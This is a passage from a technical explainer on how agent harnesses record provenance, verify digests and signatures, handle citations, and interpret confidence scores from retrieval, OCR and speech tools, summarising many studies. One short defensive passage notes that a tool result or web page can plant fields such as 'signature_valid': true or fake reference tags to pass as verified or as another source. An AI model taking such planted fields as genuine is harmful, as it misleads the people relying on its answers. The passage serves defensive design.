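wrapper_call  wasAssociatedWith  order_agent
tool_result   wasGeneratedBy     wrapper_call    (15:10)
tool_result   wasDerivedFrom     cached_sum
order_agent   actedOnBehalfOf    sales_manager
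```

| Relation | Question | Answer for the 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| `used` | What did this step read? | The wrapper read the cached sum, not the warehouses. |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | Which step produced this, and when? | The service added the counts at 06:10. |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | Which earlier data does this come from? | The eastern and southern counts |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | Who carried out the step? | The inventory service did the addition. |
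| `actedOnBehalfOf` | For whom? | The agent made the call for the sales manager. |

`used` and `wasDerivedFrom` can refer to different inputs. For example, if the wrapper also reads a settings file, the call used that file, but the 40 wasn't derived from it.

The northern warehouse doesn't appear in this graph. A reader who knows the company has three warehouses can spot the gap, but an agent may not know this. The service could record the timed-out request as a separate activity that produced no entity. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, handles gaps more generally by checking each record against a list of required parts and naming any missing evidence.

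### Why-provenance and where-provenance

In 2001, the database researchers Buneman, Khanna and Tan distinguished two kinds of provenance for a query result. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines where-provenance as the place a value originates, and why-provenance as the set of source records needed to justify the value's presence in the output. A third kind, how-provenance, covers the transformations that produced the value.

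Suppose a tool lists customers with open orders for B-114, and the list includes the name Okafor. The name's where-provenance is a cell in the customer table. Its why-provenance also includes Okafor's order, because without it Okafor wouldn't be on the list. If Okafor cancels the order, the name in the customer table stays correct but no longer belongs in the result. An agent that rechecked only the table named in a `source` field would miss the cancellation.

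The why-provenance of the 40 units is the two warehouse counts, and the how-provenance is their addition. The tool copied the 40 from the cache, but no warehouse database contains that number, so a search for the original cell would end at the cached sum.

### What the ToolUniverse audit found

A provenance record can contain only what each program passes on. Singh and colleagues audited ToolUniverse for lost information by comparing each database's website, API and wrapper.

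They sampled 63 databases and other resources at random and had Cursor, a coding agent, read the documentation, release notes and reported bugs for each. Cursor looked for disagreements between the layers and wrote queries to test them. One query asked for the disorder score of each part of a protein and for every field the tool returned. The queries never told the agent under test to look for missing data, because the aim was to see what it did unprompted.

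If the first query reproduced a suspected failure, the researchers ran four more, with different inputs where possible. Otherwise they ran two more. They used Cursor to evaluate the runs, and two of the researchers then checked its results for 15 of the databases by repeating the calls.

The audit gives no separate rate for wrappers that dropped provenance, scope or qualifiers. Its 25 wrapper failures also include missing functions and search options. The nearest figure is for source and data attribution, which accounted for 18 of the 134 problems that the team identified in the 91 failures, across all layers. The examples show more clearly what an agent loses:

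| Database | Where the loss occurred | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| BV-BRC (bacterial and viral genomes) | Wrapper | Scores for a genome's completeness and contamination, and its identifiers in other archives |
| ClinVar (genetic variants) | Wrapper | Patients' age, sex and clinical features, and how the submitter collected the data |
| Expression Atlas (gene activity) | API | The unit of each value, and the publications behind it |
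| InterPro (protein families) | API | Which version of the scanning software found a match |
| ChIP-Atlas (protein binding to DNA) | Source | The difference between the protein SMAD3 and its phosphorylated form |

The assignment of failures to layers is approximate, because some labels don't match the failures described. For example, the audit labels a cap in the API of EMDB, an archive of electron-microscopy data, as a wrapper failure. The wrapper for another archive, the CryoET Data Portal, leaves out a field, but the audit labels this as a misinterpretation by the agent.

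Singh and colleagues recommend replacing success-or-failure measures with "contextual reliability", meaning whether a result keeps the information, qualifiers, provenance, scope and meaning that a conclusion depends on. They call for automated tests of each, at deployment and regularly afterwards. They also recommend that tool providers publish known limits in machine-readable form, and that software alert the agent when a call runs into one of these limits and carry it through to the final answer. Finally, they want shared monitoring of tools, because a bug in one tool can affect tasks that combine several.

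They didn't test these proposals. The check for dropped fields would be simple to build. A program would send the same request to the API directly and through the wrapper, then list the fields that only the direct response contains. It would catch the losses in BV-BRC and ClinVar, but not the missing version in InterPro, because the API never supplied it.

### Who reads the record

Most work on provenance for agents serves people who investigate a run. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) extends the W3C provenance standard with types for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses. A developer adds one line of code above a tool's function, and the software records the inputs and outputs of every call and links them to the agent. If the tool calls a language model, a second component records that call.

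Souza and colleagues' use case is a metal 3D printer. For each layer, a simulation scores the possible settings, and a language model picks one, taking its previous decision into account. One wrong choice can therefore affect every later layer. An engineer who notices an odd decision at layer 2 can follow the provenance graph back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data, and forward to the layers that depended on it. They demonstrated five such queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, but didn't measure whether the record improved the agent's decisions.

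*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, keeps the standard's basic relations and adds `Support` and `Contradict`, which have no equivalent in the standard. An agent can derive a conclusion from a tool result that doesn't support it. For example, it might derive "only 40 units in stock" from two of the three counts, but the word "only" isn't justified without the third.

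The survey also labels each link by how it came to exist. The harness records some links directly, while a person or model infers others afterwards. The agent declares a third kind itself, for example by citing a source. These links are the weakest because the agent may not have used what it cites.

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant with similar labels. The application logs every tool call and the files it read or wrote, and the agent has no tool for writing to that log. If a command changes a file without naming it, the application compares the folder before and after the command runs. It then marks the link between the command and the file "observed", or "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have made the change. A link supported only by the model's own output stays "declared".

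The log also contains a digest of each file, so the application can detect when a written conclusion cites a chart that the agent has since redrawn, and it then marks the file as stale. The developers, who work for the company behind the assistant, compared it with two rival products, but they scored the delivered files and not the log. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how useful the log is.

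Models can also read provenance while they work. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims without enough evidence through a chain of five model calls. Each call had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, with no new evidence. In one version the models exchanged plain text. In the other they exchanged a structured record with the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history. The table shows how many claims still had the same meaning after the fifth call:

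| Chain | Plain text | With provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Same model at every step | 62.67% | 96.95% |
| Five different models | 31.33% | 95.73% |

The differences are large, but provenance may not be the cause. The structured record had a separate field for the claim, which a model could simply copy, while a model asked for a text summary is more likely to reword the claim. A fair test would include a third version with the same structure but no provenance. The models were also small (4 to 8 billion parameters) and never had to decide whether to act on a claim.

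The models often failed to copy the provenance record correctly. When the same model handled every step, between 84% and 94% of outputs at each step reproduced all the provenance correctly. In the mixed chain, only 64.6% of Mistral 7B's outputs did. Software can copy such a record without errors, so a harness shouldn't rely on the model to pass it on.

The model also doesn't need the whole graph. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that dozens of calls and thousands of retrieved documents produce a graph that is slow to query, and suggests keeping full records only for high-risk actions. For the stock order, the harness could store the graph and show the model three facts from it: the sum came from a cache, the service computed it at 06:10, and the northern warehouse is missing from it.

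### How a digest works

Provenance records often identify data by a digest, which an algorithm such as SHA-256 computes from the exact bytes of the data. The HTTP standard for digests, *Digest Fields* (RFC 9530), defines a header for sending one with a response:

```
Content-Digest: sha-256=:<digest>:

{"units": 40}
```

The recipient computes SHA-256 over the content it received and compares the result with the sender's digest. If they match, the content is the same as when the sender computed the digest. This check catches accidental damage, such as a truncated response. It doesn't stop an attacker who can change the content, because the attacker can replace the digest too.

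The comparison depends on exact bytes. `{"units":40}`, without the space, means the same thing to a program but has a different digest. A harness must therefore check the digest before it parses or reformats a result, or both sides must agree on one way to write the data. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a program that records agents' tool calls, sorts the field names alphabetically for this reason.

A wrapper that drops some fields changes the bytes, so the inventory service's digest doesn't match the text the model reads. The wrapper has to check the service's digest when the data arrives, and the harness then computes a new one for the tool result. The `wasDerivedFrom` link in the provenance record connects the two versions.

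### How a signature works

A digital signature shows who vouched for the data. The signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key that anyone can use to check its signatures. Under *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), the inventory service and the recipient would go through these steps:

1. The service chooses which parts of the exchange to sign, such as the `Content-Digest` and `Date` fields and the address in the original request.
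2. It writes their names and values in a fixed text format and signs that text with its private key.
3. It sends the signature in one header and the list of signed parts in another.
4. The recipient rebuilds the same text from the response it received and the request it sent, then checks the signature with the service's public key.
5. The recipient also recomputes the digest, because the signature covers the digest field and not the content itself.

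The signature needs to cover the request address because the content `{"units": 40}` doesn't identify the part. Without the address, somebody could return a validly signed response about C-207 when the agent asked about B-114.

The recipient must also know which keys to trust. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype whose verifier looks up the signer in a local registry and rejects withdrawn keys and expired records. The verifier can also reject a record it has already accepted, which prevents someone from presenting an old record as new.

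The stale, incomplete sum of 40 would pass all these checks, because the service did compute and sign it. A signed `Date` field only prevents anyone from making the figure look newer than it is.

In *AGENTEVAL*, a system for evaluating agents, Gao (2026) made 48 altered copies of evaluation evidence to test what digests miss. A check based only on digests accepted 36 of them. The bytes in those 36 copies were internally consistent, but the evidence no longer belonged to the right test specification, random seed or scope. Gao chose the alterations, so the proportion doesn't indicate how common such errors are. An agent that checks only a tool result's digest could likewise accept an intact result from the wrong query.

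### Who wrote the metadata

The harness, not the model, should check digests and signatures. A language model can't reliably compute SHA-256 by generating text, and it never receives the original bytes. It can also alter strings when copying them, as some models did with signed links in ContractBench. If a digest or signature doesn't match, the harness can return an error so that the fault doesn't go unnoticed.

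The harness also needs to control which fields count as verified. A tool can put any text in its result, including `"source": "official inventory"` and `"signature_valid": true`, and a web page returned by a search tool can contain the same text. This text looks the same to the model as a field that the harness added after a real check.

A signature from the tool doesn't solve this. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, points out that an agent with its own key can mark its results however it likes. The protocol's guarantee therefore depends on who set a field, not on who signed the message. *Epistemic Guard* follows a similar rule. For each tool call, it signs a receipt that records the arguments, the time, a digest of the output and whether the call succeeded. Its public interface offers no way to sign the model's prose or untrusted text from a tool.

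Model providers' signatures serve other purposes. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that its service can recognise that reasoning when a developer sends it back. The signature does not verify that a stock figure came from the inventory service.

A harness can make the difference visible by separating what it observed from what the service claimed:

```
{
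  "observed_by_harness": {
    "tool": "get_stock",
    "arguments": {"part": "B-114"},
    "returned_at": "2026-10-07T15:10:00Z",
    "signature": "valid, inventory service"
  },
  "claimed_by_service": {
    "units": 40,
    "as_of": "2026-10-07T06:10:00Z",
    "warehouses_asked": 3,
    "warehouses_answered": 2
  }
}
```

The harness builds the outer structure and places everything from the tool in the second block, so a tool can't add its own `observed_by_harness` field to the first. The valid signature shows that the claims came from the inventory service, but only the service could observe whether two warehouses really answered. If its log is wrong, the harness would have to query the warehouses directly to find out.

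## Source identifiers and citations in retrieval results

A stock figure has one source, which the harness can record once. A document search returns passages from many sources, and the agent may combine several of them in one sentence. Suppose a customer asks whether the C-207 valve can carry water at 90 °C, and the agent searches the company's technical documents. One of the passages might look like this:

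```
{
  "id": "doc-9f41c7e2-a80b-rev4",
  "address": "docs/valves/c-207",
  "title": "C-207 data sheet",
  "author": "Valve engineering",
  "published": "2025-03-02",
  "position": "page 3, paragraph 2",
  "text": "Maximum water temperature: 80 °C."
}
```

The address opens whatever the company keeps there now. The identifier refers to revision 4, so even after revision 5 replaces it, an engineer can check the sentence the agent read. The position is correct only for revision 4. The title helps a person recognise the document, although several revisions may share it. The author and date matter most when passages disagree, for example if an older data sheet gives a limit of 95 °C.

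Standard formats don't have a field for all of these. In Anthropic's *Search results*, a search-result block consists of a `source`, a `title` and a list of text blocks. The source can be any stable string, such as an address or an internal identifier. The block has no field for an author or date, so a tool has to write them into the text. Results from Anthropic's own web search do include a date, `page_age`, which *Web search tool* defines as when the site was last updated.

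A tool result that contains search-result blocks can't contain any other kind of block, so a field such as `total_matches` has to go inside one of the passages, where Claude can cite it as if it came from that document. When a search fails or finds nothing, Anthropic recommends returning plain text such as "No results found." A tool should use different wording for a failed search and an empty one.

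### From identifier to citation

In one design, the model writes the citation itself. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* describes the steps for a developer's own search tool:

1. The tool labels each passage with a short source ID, such as `turn0file1`, and may number its lines.
2. The prompt tells the model when to cite and how to write a citation.
3. The model writes the ID between special marker characters after the claim, with a line range if the developer wants one.
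4. The application finds the markers, looks up the IDs and shows the user a link.

OpenAI recommends citing blocks, such as a paragraph, because line ranges are harder for the model and whole documents are too vague for the user. Unfamiliar citation formats lead to more errors, especially when the model has little room for reasoning or the task is complex. OpenAI's sample code checks only that an ID has the right form, so `turn0file9` would pass even if the tool had returned only two files. The application also needs to compare each ID with the list of passages, as the software in MariaDB's *Citations* does.

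In the other design, the interface attaches citations to parts of the answer. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a service that splits plain text and PDFs into sentences and returns Claude's answer in pieces, each with a list of the passages that support it. Developers can supply their own blocks, which the service leaves whole. Claude chooses the source and outputs a citation in an internal format. Anthropic's software turns that into a location and copies the quoted text from the document. The developer Simon Willison connects this with "Deterministic Quoting", a pattern in which software copies quotations so that the model can't alter them.

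| Interface | Who produces the citation | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, developer's own tool | The model, following the prompt | A source ID and optional line range |
| OpenAI's *Web search* | The service, as an annotation | The page's address and title, and the part of the answer that used it |
| Anthropic | The model, with software that adds the location and quotation | A passage in the source, and the part of the answer it supports |

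The annotations from OpenAI's web search link to a page but not a passage, so a user has to find the supporting sentence. OpenAI also provides a list of every URL the model consulted. This list is often longer than the list of citations, and an auditor can use it to see which pages the model read but didn't cite.

Claude cites whole text blocks from Anthropic's search-result blocks, so a citation's precision depends on how the tool splits the text. If the tool puts an entire data sheet in one block, a citation for the temperature limit returns the whole sheet. Structured output can also have few citations or none, for example when the prompt asks for only JSON. Anthropic suggests asking for one line per field and building the JSON in code, but even then it doesn't guarantee a citation for each field.

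### Measuring citation accuracy

A citation can fail because its source doesn't exist, because the source doesn't support the claim, or because a claim that needs a source has none. Software can detect the first failure by looking up the identifier. The other two require someone to read the text, and they correspond to two measures, often called citation precision and citation recall:

```
support  = citations whose passage supports the claim / all citations
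coverage = claims with a supporting citation / claims that need one
```

Suppose an answer about the valve makes five claims that need support. Four of them have one citation each, and three of those citations are correct. Support is then 3/4, or 75%, and coverage is 3/5, or 60%. If the answer instead had only one citation, a correct one for its safest claim, support would be 100% but coverage would be 20%, so neither measure is enough alone.

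*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) measured the first kind of failure by comparing headlines that models cited with real ones, and found that most had no real counterpart. The models generated these headlines themselves, so the finding doesn't apply to passages that a tool has just returned. In an earlier version of its guide, Anthropic guaranteed that citations contain valid pointers to the documents, which rules out invented sources. A valid pointer can still lead to a sentence that doesn't support the claim. The current guide gives no figures for support or coverage.

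Designers therefore have to measure both on their own tasks. A second language model can judge whether each passage supports its claim, but labels can sway its judgment. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models chose between two answers, one labelled as new (2025) and the other as old (1950). On a set of creative-writing tasks, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 16 percentage points and a Gemini model's by 4. The models never mentioned the labels in their written reasons. A model judging citation support should therefore see the claim and the passage without the publisher or date, unless the claim is about them.

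### How source labels change answers

An agent that reads two conflicting passages has to choose one, report both or look further. Wan, Wallace and Klein's *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) is an early study of this choice. It examined the relevance and style of the evidence but not who supplied it, as Schuster, Gautam and Markert point out in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026).

Schuster and colleagues tested the effect of the source with 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. Each pair consisted of two tables that differed in one value, such as a person's nationality. Because the facts were invented, the 13 open-weight models couldn't have memorised them. The researchers measured how much the labels changed a model's choice:

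```
preference = P(answer A | tables with source labels)
           - P(answer A | same tables without labels)
```

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, a government label gave a table a 29.6-point advantage over one with no source, but only a 3.4-point advantage over one from a social media user. For that model at least, having a label mattered more than which label it was. A wrapper that keeps the source for some passages and loses it for others could therefore bias the agent towards the labelled ones.

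In Schuster and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, every model preferred a social media user's table to the government's when the user's table appeared twice, even though the second copy added no evidence. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition usually did not restore their preference for the government's table. However, when the researchers listed two agreeing social media users above a single table, the models still favoured the government. A search tool could treat copied text the same way by returning the passage once with all its sources. This layout is untested outside these questions, in which models picked an answer without first reasoning in writing.

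Real source names also affect models' choices. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of texts with the same meaning and different source labels. In one test, where models chose papers for a seminar, they picked the paper labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision. This is sensible, since a journal's reputation depends on the field.

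Other preferences are harder to defend. For 3,855 news events, models chose among articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably shifted their choices, and telling the models not to favour any source did little and sometimes strengthened the preference. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given that name, but in only 53% when given the account name `@apfactcheck`. A wrapper that replaces a publisher's name with an account name or code can therefore change how an agent weighs the same text. The test measured which source a model selected, not whether it accepted a false statement.

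### How date labels change answers

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to search results. They asked four open-weight models which of two equally relevant passages was better, then dated the preferred one 1980 and the other 2025. The models reversed their choice in between 8.9% of cases (the largest Qwen model) and 25.2% (the smallest Llama model).

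In a second test, seven models ranked 100 passages. The researchers then dated the passages a year apart, from oldest at the top to newest at the bottom, and had the models rank them again. The top ten became up to 4.8 years newer on average. That figure probably overstates the bias, because with dates in this order, any reshuffling makes the top of the list newer. Neither test included a version where all passages had the same date, so some changes may come from simply adding text. The models were also old; the newest from OpenAI was GPT-4o.

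Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, designed a cleaner test. A collection date is a document's fetch time, so it shouldn't affect which version is right. The researchers took two revisions of each of 595 Wikipedia pages and asked a question about a date after both. For example, an August 2024 revision lists a hockey player with the Columbus Blue Jackets, a July 2025 revision lists him with the Boston Bruins, and the question asks for his team on 16 July 2025:

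| | Blue Jackets revision | Bruins revision |
|---|---|---|
| Revision date, in both versions | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collection date, version 1 | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection date, version 2 | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The correct answer is the Bruins in both versions. But when the older revision had the collection date that matched the question, as in version 2, correct answers fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points across five open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B went from 77.1% to 28.3%. Answers from the older revision rose by about as much, so the models were mostly switching to that revision. On invented records, which no model could have memorised, correct answers fell by over 92 points.

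Models explicitly instructed not to select by collection time still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points on a smaller set of pages. Reasoning before answering helped more, cutting Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. Two commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages and rarely gave the outdated answer on the invented records.

The effect was much smaller when both collection dates were far from the date in the question. But agents often ask about today, and tools often fetch pages today. Oh and colleagues tested a case like this, in which a tool fetches an old mirror of a page today but cached the newer official copy yesterday. On the 497 pages suitable for this test, accuracy fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points when the older revision's collection date matched the date in the question.

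The `returned_at` field recommended earlier for a stock count could therefore do harm if a search tool attached it to every passage. A safer design keeps each passage's fetch time in the harness and shows the model the revision date under an unambiguous name. If the tool holds several revisions of a document, software can select the latest one before the date in question so that the model doesn't have to choose. A tool that lacks the newest revision would still return an outdated one.

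### Short aliases for long identifiers

People need a stable identifier to reopen the exact revision of a source, link it to a provenance record, or tell whether two agents read the same text. But a common recommendation is to leave out opaque identifiers such as `doc-9f41c7e2-a80b-rev4`, because they mean nothing to a model and it may copy them wrongly.

An alias, like the short handles proposed for links in ContractBench, meets both needs. The harness shows the model only a short label for each passage and stores the rest:

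```
alias   identifier               position             fetched
s1      doc-9f41c7e2-a80b-rev4   page 3, paragraph 2  2026-10-07T15:10Z
s2      doc-9f41c7e2-a80b-rev3   page 3, paragraph 2  2026-10-07T15:10Z
```

When the model cites `s1`, the harness replaces it with the full identifier. eCourtDate's *Citations* describes a chatbot that works this way, with `[Source 1]` in the answer standing for a long document identifier and a passage number. The model can also use `s1` in tool calls.

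Aliases must not repeat within a task. If every search starts again at `s1`, a citation to `s1` after the third search could refer to any of three passages. OpenAI avoids this by including the number of the tool call, as in `turn2file1`. The software in *Citation format* draws all its keys from one counter per session. That software also removes any reference tags already present in a tool result to avoid duplicates, which also prevents a web page from using a fake tag to pass as another source.

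An alias such as `turn2file1` is useless outside its session because it depends on the order of the tool calls. OpenAI recommends that a source keep the same ID from one run to the next. The harness should therefore replace every alias with the full identifier before the agent saves a note or passes its findings to another agent.

Short labels also make copying errors harder to detect. If a model miscopies a character of a long identifier, the lookup usually fails and the harness can report it. If the model writes `s2` instead of `s1`, the lookup succeeds and the citation points to the previous revision of the data sheet, which might give a limit of 95 °C instead of 80 °C. For claims that contain a number, the harness can check that the number appears in the cited passage. That would catch this mistake, but not a citation to a passage where the same number means something else.

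## Confidence scores from retrieval, OCR and speech recognition

A correctly cited passage can still be wrong if a machine misread the original. Suppose a customer leaves a voicemail asking for a valve for water at 80 °C. A speech recogniser transcribes the message, and the agent searches the company's documents. It finds an old data sheet that exists only as a scan, which optical character recognition (OCR) software has turned into text. Each of the three tools returns a score:

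```
{
  "transcript": {"word": "eighty", "confidence": 0.82},
  "search":     {"id": "s1", "score": 0.82},
  "scan":       {"text": "80 °C", "confidence": 0.82}
}
```

The scores look alike, but they measure different things, and none of them necessarily means an 82% chance of being right.

### What each score measures

Many search engines turn the query and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and score the passage by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A high score means the texts are similar, so a passage about another valve's temperature limit may score as high as one about the right valve. The scale can also be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that in some linear models the similarities aren't unique, and that in others they depend on a training setting. Some search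 tools add a reranker, a second model that scores how relevant each passage is to the query, but a relevant passage can still be outdated or false.

An OCR engine's confidence score measures how far the engine rates one reading of a mark above the alternatives. A smudge that could be a 3 or an 8 should get a low score, but a wrong reading can also get a high one. Errors are often hard to spot in the text because about 59% of them produce another valid word, such as "post" for "cost", according to *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* (2024). A misread digit nearly always produces another valid number.

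In speech recognition, a word posterior is the recogniser's estimate of the probability that the speaker said a particular word, given the audio. Recognisers usually compute probabilities for short stretches of sound or pieces of words, and developers combine these in different ways to score a word. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2025) compares the mean, the minimum and the product. If a word has three parts that each score 0.9, its confidence is 0.90 by the mean and 0.73 by the product.

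Scores from different speech recognisers aren't comparable either. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, ran nine of them on the same 90 English recordings. Three had the same average confidence but very different word error rates, which count wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken:

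| Recogniser | Average confidence | Word error rate | Best threshold for flagging a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 0.94 | 8% | 0.70 |
| Deepgram | 0.94 | 12% | 0.81 |
| Google | 0.94 | 24% | 0.94 |

Across all nine, only 41 to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught 36 to 64% of the errors. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers picked the best threshold for each transcript after comparing it with the correct text. They also had to exclude 7,489 words that the recognisers left out, since a missing word has no score. If a recogniser drops the "not" from "do not ship", every remaining word can still have a high score.

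### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so that 90% of the fields with a score of 0.9 are correct. One measure of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester takes fields with known answers, groups them into bins by score, and compares each bin's average score with its share of correct fields:

```
ECE = sum over bins of
      (fields in bin / all fields) × |average score - share correct|

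80 fields, average score 0.95, 72 correct:  0.80 × |0.95 - 0.90| = 0.04
20 fields, average score 0.70, 10 correct:  0.20 × |0.70 - 0.50| = 0.04

ECE = 0.08
```

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. If an OCR engine reads 90% of fields correctly and gives every field a score of 0.9, its ECE is zero, but the scores don't show which fields to check. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), also rewards a tool for separating correct fields from wrong ones.

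Even scores that a vendor advertises as calibrated may not be. TypeSafe says that its model Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, is calibrated. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev's relevance probabilities with human judgments and found that only 66% of the query–passage pairs Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. None of the other rerankers in the study was calibrated either.

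A simple correction called Platt scaling removed much of the error:

```
p' = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 - p)), and σ reverses it
a          spreads the probabilities out or squeezes them together
b          moves them all up or down
```

Zhuang and colleagues fitted `a` and `b` on 2,257 judged pairs, and the correction still worked on a later test with a different collection. The correction lets software decide how many passages to return for each query without changing their order. This scored 0.638 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 0.506 for always returning ten passages.

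Calibrated probabilities also add up to the expected number of relevant passages. For example, four passages with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 should include two relevant ones on average. *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026) uses this property to test calibration.

### Twenty fields at 95% confidence

Suppose OCR turns a supplier's delivery note into 20 fields, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.95. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole note is correct is:

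```
0.95^20 = 0.36
```

The note therefore probably contains an error, even though each field looks reliable. To be 95% sure that the whole note is correct, the agent would need a confidence of about 0.997 in every field. A tool that reports only the average, `"confidence": 0.95`, could easily give the impression that the note has a 95% chance of being correct.

Errors on a page are often related, since a crease or faint print affects several fields at once. In the extreme case where the fields are either all right or all wrong, the whole note has a 95% chance of being correct. The expected number of wrong fields is still one, the same as when errors are independent.

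### When to check a field

Checking every field would be safe but expensive. The agent should check a field when the expected loss from leaving it unchecked exceeds the cost of the check:

```
(1 - p) × cost of an error > cost of checking
```

Suppose a check against the purchase order costs $0.50. A wrong quantity costs $40 to sort out, and a wrong contact name costs $2:

| Field | p | Expected loss if unchecked | Decision |
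|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.95 | 0.05 × $40 = $2.00 | Check |
| Quantity | 0.99 | 0.01 × $40 = $0.40 | Accept |
| Contact name | 0.95 | 0.05 × $2 = $0.10 | Accept |

The break-even confidence is 0.9875 for the quantity and 0.75 for the contact name, so no single threshold for the whole note would be right for both. The OCR tool can supply `p`, but only the company knows the cost of an error.

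The rule works only if the scores are calibrated. If only 90% of the quantities with a score of 0.99 are correct, the expected loss is $4, and the agent should check them. The rule also assumes that a check finds and corrects every error. If it corrects only some, the agent has to multiply the left side by the fraction corrected. Running the same OCR engine on the same scan again would probably repeat the mistake, so that check is worth almost nothing.

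### Speech scores in prompts

Naderi, Hermann and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correct Whisper's transcripts of audiobooks in an early experiment, *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems*. One method listed the words with low confidence scores in the prompt and told the model to change only those. With the smallest Whisper model, GPT-3.5 lowered the word error rate from 8.51% to 6.65% when it could change any word, but only to 7.55% when it was limited to the listed words. Kuhn and colleagues' results suggest that about half of a recogniser's errors may not have low scores, which would explain the smaller improvement, because the instruction prevented the model from correcting those errors.

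Another method sent GPT-3.5 only the sentences that had at least one low-scoring word. On the test recordings, this lowered the smallest Whisper model's error rate from 8.13% to 6.55%, although the filter held back only 13% of the sentences. The largest Whisper model makes fewer errors, so GPT-3.5 had less to correct and more words that were already right and could be made wrong, and the error rate rose slightly, from 2.78% to 2.86%.

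Hernandez and colleagues put a score after every word, as in `HOW[1.00] MANY[0.85] RAFELLES[0.61]`, which the model should correct to "how many refills". They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 130,000 transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease, with and without the scores. The table shows word error rates in percent:

| Test recordings | Uncorrected | Corrected without scores | Only sentences with a low-scoring word corrected | Scores in the prompt |
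|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared material, read by many speakers | 15.64 | 4.69 | 4.55 | 4.95 |
| Speakers' own commands and spontaneous speech | 9.94 | 10.56 | 9.87 | 9.48 |
| TORGO, a different database | 10.83 | 20.01 | 10.73 | 10.58 |

The model without scores often changed words that were already right. For example, it replaced "teased" with "asked", a far more common word in its training data. The scores prevented most of these errors on TORGO, but the corrected transcripts were barely better than the originals.

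That small gain also depended on how the researchers computed the scores. They tried twelve versions, and the table gives the best results. When they used Whisper's transcripts of TORGO instead, only one of the twelve beat the uncorrected text, and the worst raised the error rate from 8.64% to 15.40%. They didn't test a model with shuffled scores, which would have shown how much it relied on them. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model without this training would use the scores.

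People don't necessarily benefit from marked words either. In Kuhn and colleagues' user study, 36 people corrected transcripts as the audio played. They removed 47% of the errors when the transcript had no marked words and 48% when it did, though they were more likely to edit a marked word.

### OCR scores in prompts

There seems to be no good study that compares a language model's corrections of the same OCR text with and without confidence marks. One obstacle is that datasets for correcting OCR text usually leave out the engine's confidence scores, as *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* points out.

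Such a study would have to compare the marks with ordinary correction, which can work well on its own. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), correction by language models lowered the character error rate of Microsoft's Azure OCR on historical newspapers from 4.63% to between 2.23% and 4.42%, depending on the model. Smaller models tended to add text.

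The closest evidence comes from an experiment with perfect marks. Fonseca Cacho (2026), in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, used the correct text to locate every error in historical documents, then had Qwen3-8B correct them in several ways:

| Method | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 2.75% |
| Replace each marked error separately | 5.62% |
| Rewrite the whole text without marks | 2.47% |
| Rewrite the whole text, then undo changes outside the marked errors | 2.29% |

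Even with the exact locations, replacing errors one by one made the text worse. The model often repeated the OCR error, and in 970 cases it also copied text that followed the error. A different prompt format that prevented this copying brought the rate down to 2.55%, so the original format caused much of the damage. The marks helped most when software used them to undo unnecessary changes. Real OCR scores would mark errors far less accurately, and the experiment used only one small model.

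### Retrieval scores in prompts

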